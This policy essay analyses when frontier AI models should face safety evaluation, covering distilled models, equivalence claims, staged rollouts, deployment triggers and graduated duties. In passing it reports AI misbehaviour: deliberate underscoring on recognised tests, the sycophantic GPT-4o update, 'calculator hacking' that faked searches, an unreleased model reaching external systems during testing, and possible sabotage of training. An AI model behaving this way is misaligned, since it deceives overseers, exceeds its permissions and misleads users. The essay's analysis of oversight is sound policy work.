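The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train, or one distilled from such a model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the final law keeps only the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The change was part of a wider alignment with California and doesn't seem to reflect a finding that distilled models are safe.

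A student can still be covered if its own training passes the threshold. The amended text from the New York State Senate also counts later changes that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". So the large model's training probably counts if a developer shrinks that model by deleting some of its weights and retraining the rest, but probably not if the developer trains a new small model from scratch on the large one's answers. A user might barely be able to tell the two small models apart, but only one would need a transparency report. The EU's presumption of systemic risk starts at a tenth of New York's threshold, so it will include more students.

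The argument for a lighter evaluation is strongest for capabilities, since a student rarely surpasses its teacher in every area. It is weaker for safeguards. A student that learned from the teacher's answers to coding questions may not have learned when to refuse, and filters that ran alongside the teacher don't come with the weights. A small model is also easier to run on private hardware, where nobody monitors its use.

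Low cost can itself increase the risk. Suppose teacher and student each break into a test network in 10% of attempts, but the student costs a tenth as much to run. For the price of one attempt with the teacher, an attacker gets ten with the student. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, compared with 10% for the same money spent on the teacher, even though the two models have the same benchmark score.

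### "Not a frontier model"

GPT-4.1 is the best-known case of a developer skipping a safety report because it said the model was not a frontier advance. The model was a clear improvement on GPT-4o, which many customers would be replacing. By OpenAI's figures, it solved 54.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o. It could also take in about eight times as much text. Under the device test, differences like these would call for supporting data.

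OpenAI could have made a reasonable argument by comparing GPT-4.1 with o3, a stronger model it released two days later with a system card. If GPT-4.1 scored below o3 on every dangerous-capability test, o3 could have served as the reference model for those risks. But OpenAI would have had to name the reference and publish the scores. Saying that a model isn't at the frontier doesn't show that the stronger model is safe, or that the weaker one refuses harmful requests as reliably. OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 the following month, when it added the model to ChatGPT.

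In June 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 did not cross its threshold for cyber risk. This is a better kind of argument because it rests on tests that an outsider could repeat. Google could have used the GPT-4.1 argument for its 2026 Flash models, since Flash is its lighter and cheaper line, but it published a card for each.

The argument has also lost most of its legal force in California, where a compute threshold determines whether a model needs a transparency report, regardless of how the model compares with the developer's best.

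### Evidence that two models are equally safe

Two models with the same benchmark score can differ in important ways. Suppose an old model and a new one each solve 80 of 200 hacking tasks. The old model solves 80 easy tasks, while the new one solves 70 easy tasks and 10 that would challenge an expert. Only the new model could help a skilled attacker. Scores near the top of a test are even less informative, because two models that both score 98% may perform very differently on harder tasks.

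Test conditions also affect the comparison. Lightweight benchmarks often give a model little time and few tools, and the new model may benefit more than the old one from having more of each. A model that recognises a test may deliberately score lower. Two models may refuse the same share of plainly worded harmful requests even though one of them gives in after ten minutes of persuasion.

Risks can also change after the comparison. FDA guidance on clinical data lists a newly identified or increased risk among the situations in which a 510(k) may need results from patients. The equivalent for AI would be a new attack technique. If someone finds a way to get the reference model to do much more hacking, the developer should try the technique on the new model before relying on the old comparison again.

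A persuasive case for equivalence would therefore need more than two matching scores:

- The developer names one fully evaluated reference model and sets the permitted difference before testing.
- It runs both models on the same tasks, with the same tools and budget, and reports which tasks each one solved.
- It tests both without safeguards, after a serious effort to bring out their abilities, and then attacks the safeguarded versions.
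- It lists what changed in the training data, methods, tools, price and intended users, and explains why none of these changes raises a new question.
- It includes some open-ended testing, because a fixed set of tasks can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to measure.

This is a lot of work for a small update, and a developer might reasonably conclude that a full evaluation would be simpler. But for a student model or a minor version, much of the work could be automated, and the developer would already have the reference model's results for most tasks.

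Someone outside the developer should also check the comparison. The Code waives outside evaluation for models that the developer itself has found to be similarly safe, so nobody independent has to test that finding before release. An outside evaluator wouldn't need to repeat every test, because running both models on a few hundred tasks the developer had never seen would expose most careless comparisons and some dishonest ones.

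## What a gradual rollout can detect

Comparing a new model with an old one can only reveal differences that somebody thought to measure. Software companies look for faults another way, by giving a new version to a small share of users, watching what happens, and widening access if nothing goes wrong. Some AI developers argue that AI safety also depends on learning this way. If they are right, a gate that requires a model to pass a long list of tests before any release could delay the most informative test, which is the limited release itself.

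### The argument for learning from release

Google's reliability engineers assume that every new release may contain bugs, because some bugs appear only in the live service (Hilton, *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, 2017). Google's *Canarying Releases* reports that most of the company's incidents begin with a software or configuration change. Test environments never match the live one exactly, so some defects will get through, but the company can limit how many people encounter them first.

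OpenAI makes a similar argument about AI and calls the practice iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it treats safety as a science, "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". OpenAI once pictured artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, arriving in a single jump. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, it says it now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and that the way to make the next one safe is "to learn from the current system". OpenAI gives its caution over GPT-2 as an example of the older view, although it also released GPT-2 in stages.

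Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that this reasoning biases the company towards releasing a model unless it has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). MIRI, a research institute concerned with extinction risk from AI, rejects the principle for the most dangerous systems. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence might cause human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to prevent that. OpenAI accepts part of this objection. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it wrote that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans.

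Each side has a good argument about a different kind of failure. A developer can learn from many wrong answers and fix the model, but can't do that after a failure that leaves no chance to try again.

### Canaries, flags and rollback

The standard method is the canary release. Engineers send a small share of traffic to the new version (the canary), keep the rest on the old one (the control), and compare the two for a limited time. In Google's example, the new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. Engineers have to measure the two groups separately because they could mistake that overall rate for ordinary noise.

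Three other tools often go with canaries:

- A *feature flag* is a switch that turns part of a release on or off for chosen users. The software company Blameless, in *Canary Deployments*, describes dividing its releases into flagged features and rolling them out step by step.
- An *A/B test* also splits users between two versions, often to find out which one they prefer.
- *Rollback* returns users to the old version. It can be automatic when the canary's error rate rises too far above the control's.

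Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. That is a large benefit, but the other three quarters would still happen.

Canaries work best on faults that are frequent enough to appear in a small group and that a person or an automatic check can recognise. They also work best when the developer hears about the fault before giving the new version to more people, and can undo the damage as well as the release. A web page that fails to load meets all four conditions. The damage from a data leak can't be undone, and Google notes that its calculations leave such incidents out.

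### How many sessions it takes

If a failure has probability *p* in each session, and sessions are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure that happens once in a million sessions, this gives:

| Sessions | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

If a failure occurs on average once in a million sessions, a trial of 10,000 sessions would show no failures about 99 times out of 100. A product with 100 million sessions a day would have about 100 failures every day.

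The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when no failures have been seen. If (1 − *p*)ⁿ is 5%, then *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after *n* sessions without a failure, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. Drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. After 10,000 sessions without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures a day at 100 million daily sessions.

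By this rule, if one stage of a rollout ends without a failure and the next has *k* times as many sessions, the developer should be prepared for about 3*k* failures. In the invented release, moving from 20,000 partner users to 5 million people multiplies the number of users by 250. Even if the partners had no failures, the larger group could have about 750 over the same length of time, assuming that people in both groups use the model equally often. If each stage had only ten times as many users as the one before, a stage that followed a failure-free one could have about 30.

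These figures hold only if the developer notices every failure. If it notices only one in 100, it needs 100 times as many sessions, or about 300 million for a 95% chance of noticing a failure that occurs once in a million sessions.

A small test can yield more information if evaluators measure how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) estimated how often each question would produce a dangerous answer when asked repeatedly, even if the model usually refused. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability of a dangerous answer that only one question in *n* exceeds. They found that −log *Q*(*n*) follows a power law, so it shrinks by the same proportion each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous question in 100 produces a dangerous answer 0.034% of the time, and the most dangerous in 1,000 does so 0.25% of the time. The power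 law then predicts about 1.1% for the most dangerous question in 10,000 and 3.4% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

In tests of misuse, Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method depends on later questions resembling the ones already tested, so it can't predict a new kind of attack.

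### What a canary misses

Released models also receive more varied inputs than models in testing, as *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out, and some of that variety comes from malicious users. If only one of a model's users would use it to attack a hospital's network, a random 1% canary has a 99% chance of excluding that person. A trial limited to vetted partners is even less likely to include the attacker. An attacker who gets help from the model has no reason to click thumbs-down, so the session may look like a satisfied customer's. The victims probably won't know which model was involved.

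A trial can end before slow harms become visible. A person who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may rate it highly for months. Google advises engineers to match the length of a canary to the pace of releases, which is sensible for finding crashes. But a developer that follows this advice and releases a model every ten weeks would never run a trial long enough to find a harm that takes six months to develop.

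Rare, severe failures are the worst fit. The canary might detect one, but only by letting it happen.

Real use reveals problems that tests miss, including uses nobody expected and changes in tone that are hard to score. It also gives the model fewer clues that someone is evaluating it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. The model classed at least 98.9% of the records from each group of standard evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations.

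Developers can get some of this realism without exposing anyone to the new model. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. For types of misbehaviour whose rate later changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the subset of cases where they could be compared with tests built from deliberately difficult prompts, the replays were right 92% of the time and the tests 54%.

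The method's one large error was to underestimate how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", which means using a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. At the actual rate, 10,000 real conversations would have had a 97% chance of including at least one case, although a user who got a plausible answer might not have noticed anything wrong.

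Replays, like canaries, are poor at catching very rare failures. A million replays have only about a 10% chance of showing a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Old conversations also can't show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had. Still, developers can run replays before release, which weakens the claim that they have to expose people to a model to learn how it behaves in ordinary use.

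### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI came to launch a sycophantic model update. Automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and the safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI had to weigh the experts' doubts against the users' approval, and it launched the update.

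The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Like the new reward, the A/B test largely measured whether people liked the answers. Many people like flattery, so a larger test might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. In its first statement, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

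OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Within three days, real use had exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, which supports the case for iterative deployment. But the rollout had taken only about a day, so the update had already reached everyone by the time OpenAI discovered the fault. Rollback also couldn't undo any decisions people had made on the model's advice.

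OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and announce even subtle updates. It also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates. Most of these changes strengthen the checks before a full launch, and only the alpha phase adds a new stage of exposure to users.

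### CrowdStrike's content updates

CrowdStrike sells software that protects companies' computers from hackers. In 2024 it was already releasing new code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it also released 10 to 12 updates a day to its "content", the files that tell the code which suspicious behaviour to look for, and it sent each of these to all customers at once.

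On 19 July 2024 one of these updates crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call systems stopped working. The insurer Parametrix estimated losses of $5.4 billion, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing record, *An Outage Strikes* (2025).

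CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of content introduced that February, which had 21 fields although the code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first, because every earlier file had a wildcard in the 21st field and the code never had to read a value for it. One of the July files required a specific value there, so the code tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. An automatic validator had approved the file because it was written on the assumption that the code would supply 21 values.

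CrowdStrike had relied partly on the success of four earlier files of the same type. None of those files had used the 21st field, so their success was not evidence about it. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it treated a month of trouble-free conversation as evidence that a model was safe to connect to a company's email.

A canary would almost certainly have caught the fault, because the crashes were frequent, obvious and immediate. A few hundred computers would probably have been enough. Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but at first people had to repair the crashed ones by hand, and it took until 29 July to get about 99% of them back online.

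Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told Congress that the company had not treated content as code because it was "strictly configuration information". The distinction was technically reasonable but a poor guide to risk, since a bad file of either kind could crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike now releases content in stages too. After each stage it waits and collects data before continuing, and it can roll the update back. Customers can delay or refuse updates, though Meyers warned that those who wait go without the latest information about threats. CrowdStrike also fixed the code so it can't read past the end of the list.

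System prompts, filters and tool settings are AI developers' equivalents of content. OpenAI's Sunday-night edit to GPT-4o's system prompt was useful because it worked quickly, but a bad edit could spread just as fast. OpenAI had also considered the April update too subtle to announce. A rollout rule should therefore classify a change by the worst it could do and the number of people it would reach, regardless of file type. An urgent repair could go through the stages in an hour instead of skipping them.

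### Combining gates with monitoring

A gate before a stage relies on evidence gathered before anyone at that stage uses the model, while monitoring during the stage relies on what happens to those people and to anyone else the model affects. The rule of three can help a developer decide which to rely on. If the developer could accept 30 failures of some kind in the next stage, such as rude answers, it can expand tenfold after a stage with no such failures and keep monitoring. If even one failure would be unacceptable, as with help in making a biological weapon, a stage with no failures is not enough, and the developer has to depend on dangerous-capability tests and safeguards in place before the next stage begins.

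A rollout plan can combine the two by setting entry tests, a maximum size, a minimum wait and stop conditions for each stage. The plan below is for a hosted model, and its numbers are invented.

| Stage | Gate before it | Minimum wait | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 staff | Dangerous-capability and misbehaviour tests | 10 days | The model exceeds its permissions once |
| 20,000 users at partner firms | Outside attacks on the safeguards | 14 days | There is one confirmed case of serious misuse |
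| 200,000 members of the public | Replays of past conversations, and hands-on review by experts | 7 days | A tracked misbehaviour is twice as common as in the old model |
| 2 million members of the public | Repair and retesting of the faults found so far | 14 days | Any earlier stop condition is met |
| Everyone | Review of the results from every stage | None | Any earlier stop condition is met |

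If each person in the third stage has two sessions a day, the week will produce 2.8 million sessions. A failure that occurs once in a million sessions would then have about a 94% chance of appearing at least once. Users may not report it, so automatic checks would have to recognise it. The limits would apply whether or not the developer calls the stage "experimental".

The developer should write down the stop conditions before each stage begins. OpenAI already had encouraging results from users when it had to decide how much weight to give its expert testers' doubts, and those results made the doubts easier to dismiss. A rule against launching while expert testers have unresolved doubts would have stopped the update. When a stop condition is met, users should return to the old version automatically while people investigate. A repaired model should go back to the earliest stage that the repair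 could affect, unless an authorised change plan already covers the repair.

Slow harms are hard to detect once everyone has the new model. Without a control group, it is hard to tell whether the model or something else is making people more dependent or more isolated. As a further measure, the developer could keep a random 1% of users on the old model for six months, provided that the old model has no serious fault that the new one fixes. With a new model every ten weeks, the developer would be running two or three old versions at a time. This would cost money, but it would also keep a recent version ready for rollback.

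## The competing definitions applied to one release

A developer can attach tests to every stage of a rollout, but a legal duty to evaluate must be tied to a date. In the hypothetical release, the competing definitions put that date between day 5 and day 100. One way to compare them is to count the user-days before the gate, meaning the number of people with access multiplied by the number of days they have had it.

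### Exposure before each gate

The count starts on day 5, because before then the training team only tests the model. It assumes that staff, partners and experimental users keep their access once they have it, and that nobody belongs to two groups.

| Trigger | Gate | Working | User-days before the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Day 5 | None | 0 |
| Any outside access | Day 20 | 2,000 × 15 | 30,000 |
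| Outside access other than evaluation, if anonymous public testing counts as deployment | Day 30 | 2,000 × 25 + 50 × 10 | 50,500 |
| Outside access other than evaluation, if anonymous public testing doesn't count | Day 40 | 2,000 × 35 + 50 × 20 + 10,000 × 10 | 171,000 |
| Open release, whatever its label | Day 60 | 2,000 × 55 + 50 × 20 + 10,000 × 10 + 20,000 × 20 | 611,000 |
| General availability | Day 100 | 2,000 × 95 + 50 × 20 + 10,000 × 10 + 20,000 × 60 + 5,000,000 × 40 | 201,491,000 |

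Moving the gate from general availability to the open release removes 99.7% of the exposure. Moving it even earlier removes at most the remaining 611,000 user-days. A legislator who cared only about the number of people exposed could therefore disregard the developer's label and put the gate at day 60 rather than earlier.

The EU AI Act has no row because its date depends on where the model is available. If one of the partner firms is in the EU, the developer probably places the model on the market on day 40. Otherwise it does so on day 60, if people in the EU can use the experimental release. A capability trigger has no row either, because it sets no date until somebody runs the test.

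The update on day 130 starts a new count. If the update is untested and reaches at least the 5 million people who had the experimental version, it accumulates 611,000 user-days within about three hours.

### Why user-days are not risk

A day of access can mean very different things for a developer's staff and for a customer. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that staff, unlike customers, may be able to use a version with no refusal training, rewrite its system prompt, and connect it to other AI systems. The model itself may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code, and launch training runs. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

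By day 100, staff account for 190,000 user-days and experimental users for 200 million. The two groups pose equal risk only if a staff member's day is about 1,050 times as dangerous as a chat user's. For some risks, such as help with a weapon, a staff member's day is probably less dangerous, because a vetted employee is less likely than a stranger to want that help. Nearly all of that risk therefore comes from the public. For sabotage of the next model's training, a staff member's day is far more than 1,050 times as dangerous, because a chat user can't start a training run.

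User-days also don't measure how much work each person gets out of the model. Kwon and Casper describe one alternative, a limit on cumulative inference compute, which is the total computing power used to produce a model's output. A developer would find that harder to manipulate than a headcount, though it doesn't measure risk directly either.

Some incidents happen before a model has accumulated any user-days. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. None of the triggers in the table would have come before this incident, because internal testing does not count as use. OpenAI has since proposed an earlier trigger in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which says developers should have to produce structured safety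 documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company would like this documentation to reach the standard of a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls that an aspiration for now.

### Ways to comply on paper

Every trigger leaves the developer a cheap way to meet the rule, or postpone it, while people are already using the model.

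| Trigger | Cheapest way to comply on paper | Drafting remedy |
|---|---|---|
| General availability | Call the model a preview indefinitely | Conditions that a release must meet to count as a trial, whatever its name |
| Open release | Run a waiting list and accept everybody on it | A limit on numbers that includes partners' employees and customers |
| Outside access other than evaluation | Write "evaluation" into the contract | Limits on numbers, fees, duration and use of the output |
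| Any outside access | Keep the model in-house and sell its results | Treat paid work by the model as access |
| Placing on the EU market | Launch somewhere else first | The earliest of several triggers |
| Internal use | Describe the staff's work as testing | A trigger based on where the output goes, and a dated record of access |
| Capability | Test late, or with weak methods | Fixed dates for tests, and an outside evaluator |
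| Change | Divide a large change into small ones | A fixed reference model |

Several of these loopholes depend on a word that describes the developer's intention, such as "evaluation" or "testing". Conditions that somebody can check would be better. For example, a statute could exempt outside access for evaluation only if:

- no more than 1,000 people have access at once;
- the access ends within 30 days, counting all versions of the same model together;
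- nobody pays the developer for it;
- nobody uses the output for other work;
- the developer records the access before it begins.

The 50 red-teamers would qualify, but the comparison site would not, because it has 10,000 visitors a day. The gate would therefore fall on day 30, and the law would no longer be ambiguous. A legislator who considers blind voting harmless could allow more visitors and cap the number of questions each may ask. In either case, the date would not depend on how anyone describes their purpose.

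The conditions work only when applied together. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so a ban on fees alone might have left their early access exempt. The condition on output would have ended the exemption as soon as a partner used the model to help patch a product.

The start of internal use is harder to date because, as Kwon and Casper point out, a model can pass from experiment to daily reliance without a clear moment of deployment. One option they describe is to ask whether the company relies on the model for consequential work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These questions are relevant, but a regulator would have trouble checking the answers. A limit on computing power is easier to check but may cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. A statute could use both approaches,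 applying the gate when the model's output first enters a real product or training run, or when the model has used a set amount of inference compute, whichever comes first. A developer could then call a whole department's work a test only until the model reached the compute limit.

"Whichever is earlier" is useful more generally. Staff nearly always use a model first, but listing other triggers alongside internal use protects against a false account of when that use began. A developer might insist that its staff did nothing but test the model until day 40. It could hardly deny that 20,000 people at partner firms began using it then, because the partners have their own records.

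The dated record would show, for each group with access, the hash of the checkpoint, the start and end dates, the number of people, the tools and permissions, and which safeguards were on. The invented release would need fewer than a dozen entries. Such a record would establish when the British institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro and when the first Glasswing partners started work. Kwon and Casper discuss auditable records of changes, evaluations and incidents as one of several options, none of which they recommend. They also point out that a regulator can't ask for the records of an internal model it doesn't know exists. The developer should therefore have to file each entry with an auditor or authority at the time of the event it records, which would also prevent backdating.

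For the update on day 130, the statute could prevent drift by naming the checkpoint from day 0 as the reference model until another version passes a full evaluation.

### Where recent proposals would put the gate

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of September 2025 comes close to using any outside access as its trigger. As Kwon and Casper quote it, a developer "deploys" a system by releasing it or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". The invented release probably meets that definition on day 20. The bill would require all covered developers to take part in the government's testing programme, but its ban applies only to deployment, so a company that kept its model in-house could break the testing requirement without facing the ban.

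One proposed version of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act went further, defining "deploy" as "put into effect or commercialize". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that "put into effect" covers internal use, since otherwise "commercialize" would have been enough. That reading would put the gate at day 5, although "put into effect" leaves room to dispute when testing ended.

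Other proposals focus on release to the public. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for a mandatory review of frontier models before public release, which would be day 60 if an experimental release counts. A model like Mythos Preview, which went only to selected partners, might never need the review. In November 2026, three members of Congress published an outline of the bipartisan SAFE AI Act. One of them, Celeste Maloy, said that companies should show they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That phrase is a sponsor's description, not a legal definition, and the sponsors are still asking for comments on the text. If "wide use" became the trigger, the limited-access release on day 40 could easily fall outside it.

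The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would impose different duties at different stages. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers' safety frameworks would have to cover decisions about internal use as well as deployment, and an independent auditor would check compliance every year. The duty to publish would apply later, before or when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. This resembles California's arrangement but adds a federal audit and minimum requirements.

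### The case against early gates

Clear drafting can fix the date of an early gate, but the gate itself still has costs, and some of them are large.

An early gate can delay the people best placed to find a model's faults. Under a literal "any outside access" rule, the developer would have to finish its evaluations before bringing in outside red-teamers. If the gate came before internal use and required outside results, staff would have to wait for those results. Red-teaming takes 20 days in the invented release, so internal use could not begin before day 20, even if the red-teamers started on day 0. Some companies would have to reverse their usual order. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said that outsiders had finished certain tests, including those for scheming and cyber-offence, before broad internal deployment, while another said that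 its external tests had finished only afterwards.

Tests on an unfinished model may also be poor evidence about the finished one. Companies often let staff use a checkpoint and then keep training it. If three such checkpoints came before the final one, fully evaluating each would quadruple the work, and three of the four reports would describe models that no customer ever used. Short early tests can also miss important problems. annawang notes that more capable models show faults that take longer to surface, such as those involving long tasks, memory or swarms of agents. A gate that blocked further training as well as use could give the developer a reason to set aside fewer checkpoints for testing, which is partly why annawang rejects that version.

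Internal use is risky even when the checkpoint is temporary, since a flawed model can damage the company's code before its replacement arrives. So the argument is much stronger against repeating every test than against testing early.

Smaller developers would feel the cost more, because a test suite costs about the same to run whatever the company's revenue. The FRONTIER Act would address this by increasing requirements with developer size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the bill, as saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that every frontier developer would publish reports on new models and report serious incidents. Large developers would also need a third party to certify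 that they follow their chosen framework. Only very large ones would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety practices are adequate.

A computing threshold already excludes most small companies, so the problem is smaller than it first appears. If a model costs $100 million to train, a $2 million evaluation adds 2% to that cost. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, since a company with few customers can still have enough investors' money to train a powerful model. It makes sense to exempt such a company from some paperwork, but not from the dangerous-capability tests.

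Delay also hurts defenders. Postponing the limited-access release by 14 days would take away 280,000 user-days from the 20,000 partner users, more than the total exposure before day 40. If those users are repairing hospital software, each of those days has value, and attackers with a comparable model won't wait. This is the most serious drawback of delaying a model like Mythos Preview. But the developer has had the final checkpoint since day 0, and an evaluation that starts then and takes less than 40 days doesn't delay the partners. The objection therefore applies mainly to gates that require slow work to begin late.

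Developers may also face several reviews of the same model. The 2026 executive order could give the US government access for up to 30 days before the partners start on day 40. A California report would be due on day 40, and an EU Model Report on day 40 or 60. An earlier gate under another law would add one more review. Congress could replace some of these rules. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that both the FRONTIER Act and a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The SAFE AI Act would instead set "a floor – not a ceiling", in Representative Sara Jacobs's words, and let states add stronger protections. That would preserve stricter state gates but leave some duplication.

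Government reviewers are scarce, too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a framework that would require an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before each release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and developers could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the gate would constrain developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Earlier gates would add to CAISI's workload. If five companies each released a model every ten weeks, CAISI would have 26 to review in a year. If it also had to review three internal checkpoints before each release, it would have 104 reviews to do. For any it couldn't finish in time, developers would only have to wait for the deadline to pass.

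### Graduated duties

The duties don't all have to apply at the same gate, though many of these objections assume they do. A rule could require a few quick tests before staff use a model and leave publication and outside review until later.

Companies already spread their safety work across stages. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment among the features company policies share. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different measures for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment "at scale" for external deployment.

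*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar progression for regulators. Companies would first share their own test results, outside bodies would later run tests themselves, and regulators might eventually decide whether to authorise a release. These steps would take years as institutions developed, but a single release could follow the same order.

Applied to the invented release, graduated duties might look like this:

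| Deadline | Next stage | Duties | User-days so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | Internal use | Full misbehaviour tests, quick dangerous-capability tests, first entry in the access record | 0 |
| Day 20 | Outside red-teaming | New entry in the record | 30,000 |
| Day 30 | Anonymous public testing | Basic tests of refusals, and a cap on questions per visitor | 50,500 |
| Day 40 | Limited-access release | Full dangerous-capability evaluation, with the results sent to an authority | 171,000 |
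| Day 60 | Experimental release | Published model card, and outside review of the evaluations and safeguards | 611,000 |
| Day 100 | General availability | None, if the model and its safeguards haven't changed | 201,491,000 |
| Day 130 | Update | Comparison with the day-0 checkpoint | New count |

Suppose the outside work takes 40 days, 20 for red-teaming and 20 for the review. Under the graduated plan, it fits between days 20 and 60 without moving any stage. If a rule required all of it before internal use, the staff would have to wait until day 40 even if the work began on day 0, and would lose 70,000 user-days. If the later stages kept their spacing, the experimental release would also slip by 35 days, and its 5 million users would lose 175 million user-days. Each user-day brings possible benefit as well as exposure, so moving the outside review forward would sacrifice a lot of possible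 benefit.

The plan almost completely resolves the objection about red-teamers, since they can start once the quick tests are done. It also makes temporary checkpoints less work to test, because the developer can automate and repeat the quick tests. It does less to reduce duplicated reviews. To reduce those, the authorities would have to accept the same evidence, for instance by letting a developer send its day-40 results to California, Brussels and Washington in one format.

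Graduated duties can leave risky early uses lightly checked if the law bases them only on the number of users. *Mandatory Safety Thresholds*, a working paper from the Safe AI for Humanity Foundation, would require an independent audit of a frontier model once it has more than a million users, or earlier if its use is sensitive. In the invented release, the user threshold would not apply until day 60. A scale based only on user numbers would put the lightest check just before 2,000 people get privileged access. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses out of public view. The table therefore puts the full misbehaviour tests first, since the model's own conduct is the main worry inside a company. Tests of whether it refuses outsiders' requests can wait until just before outsiders get access.

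Quick tests will miss some dangerous abilities. If they detect four out of five dangerous models, the remaining one will enter internal use and may stay there for five weeks before the full evaluation finds the problem. The developer could limit the damage by restricting the model's permissions until day 40, for example by allowing it only to read code and report flaws.

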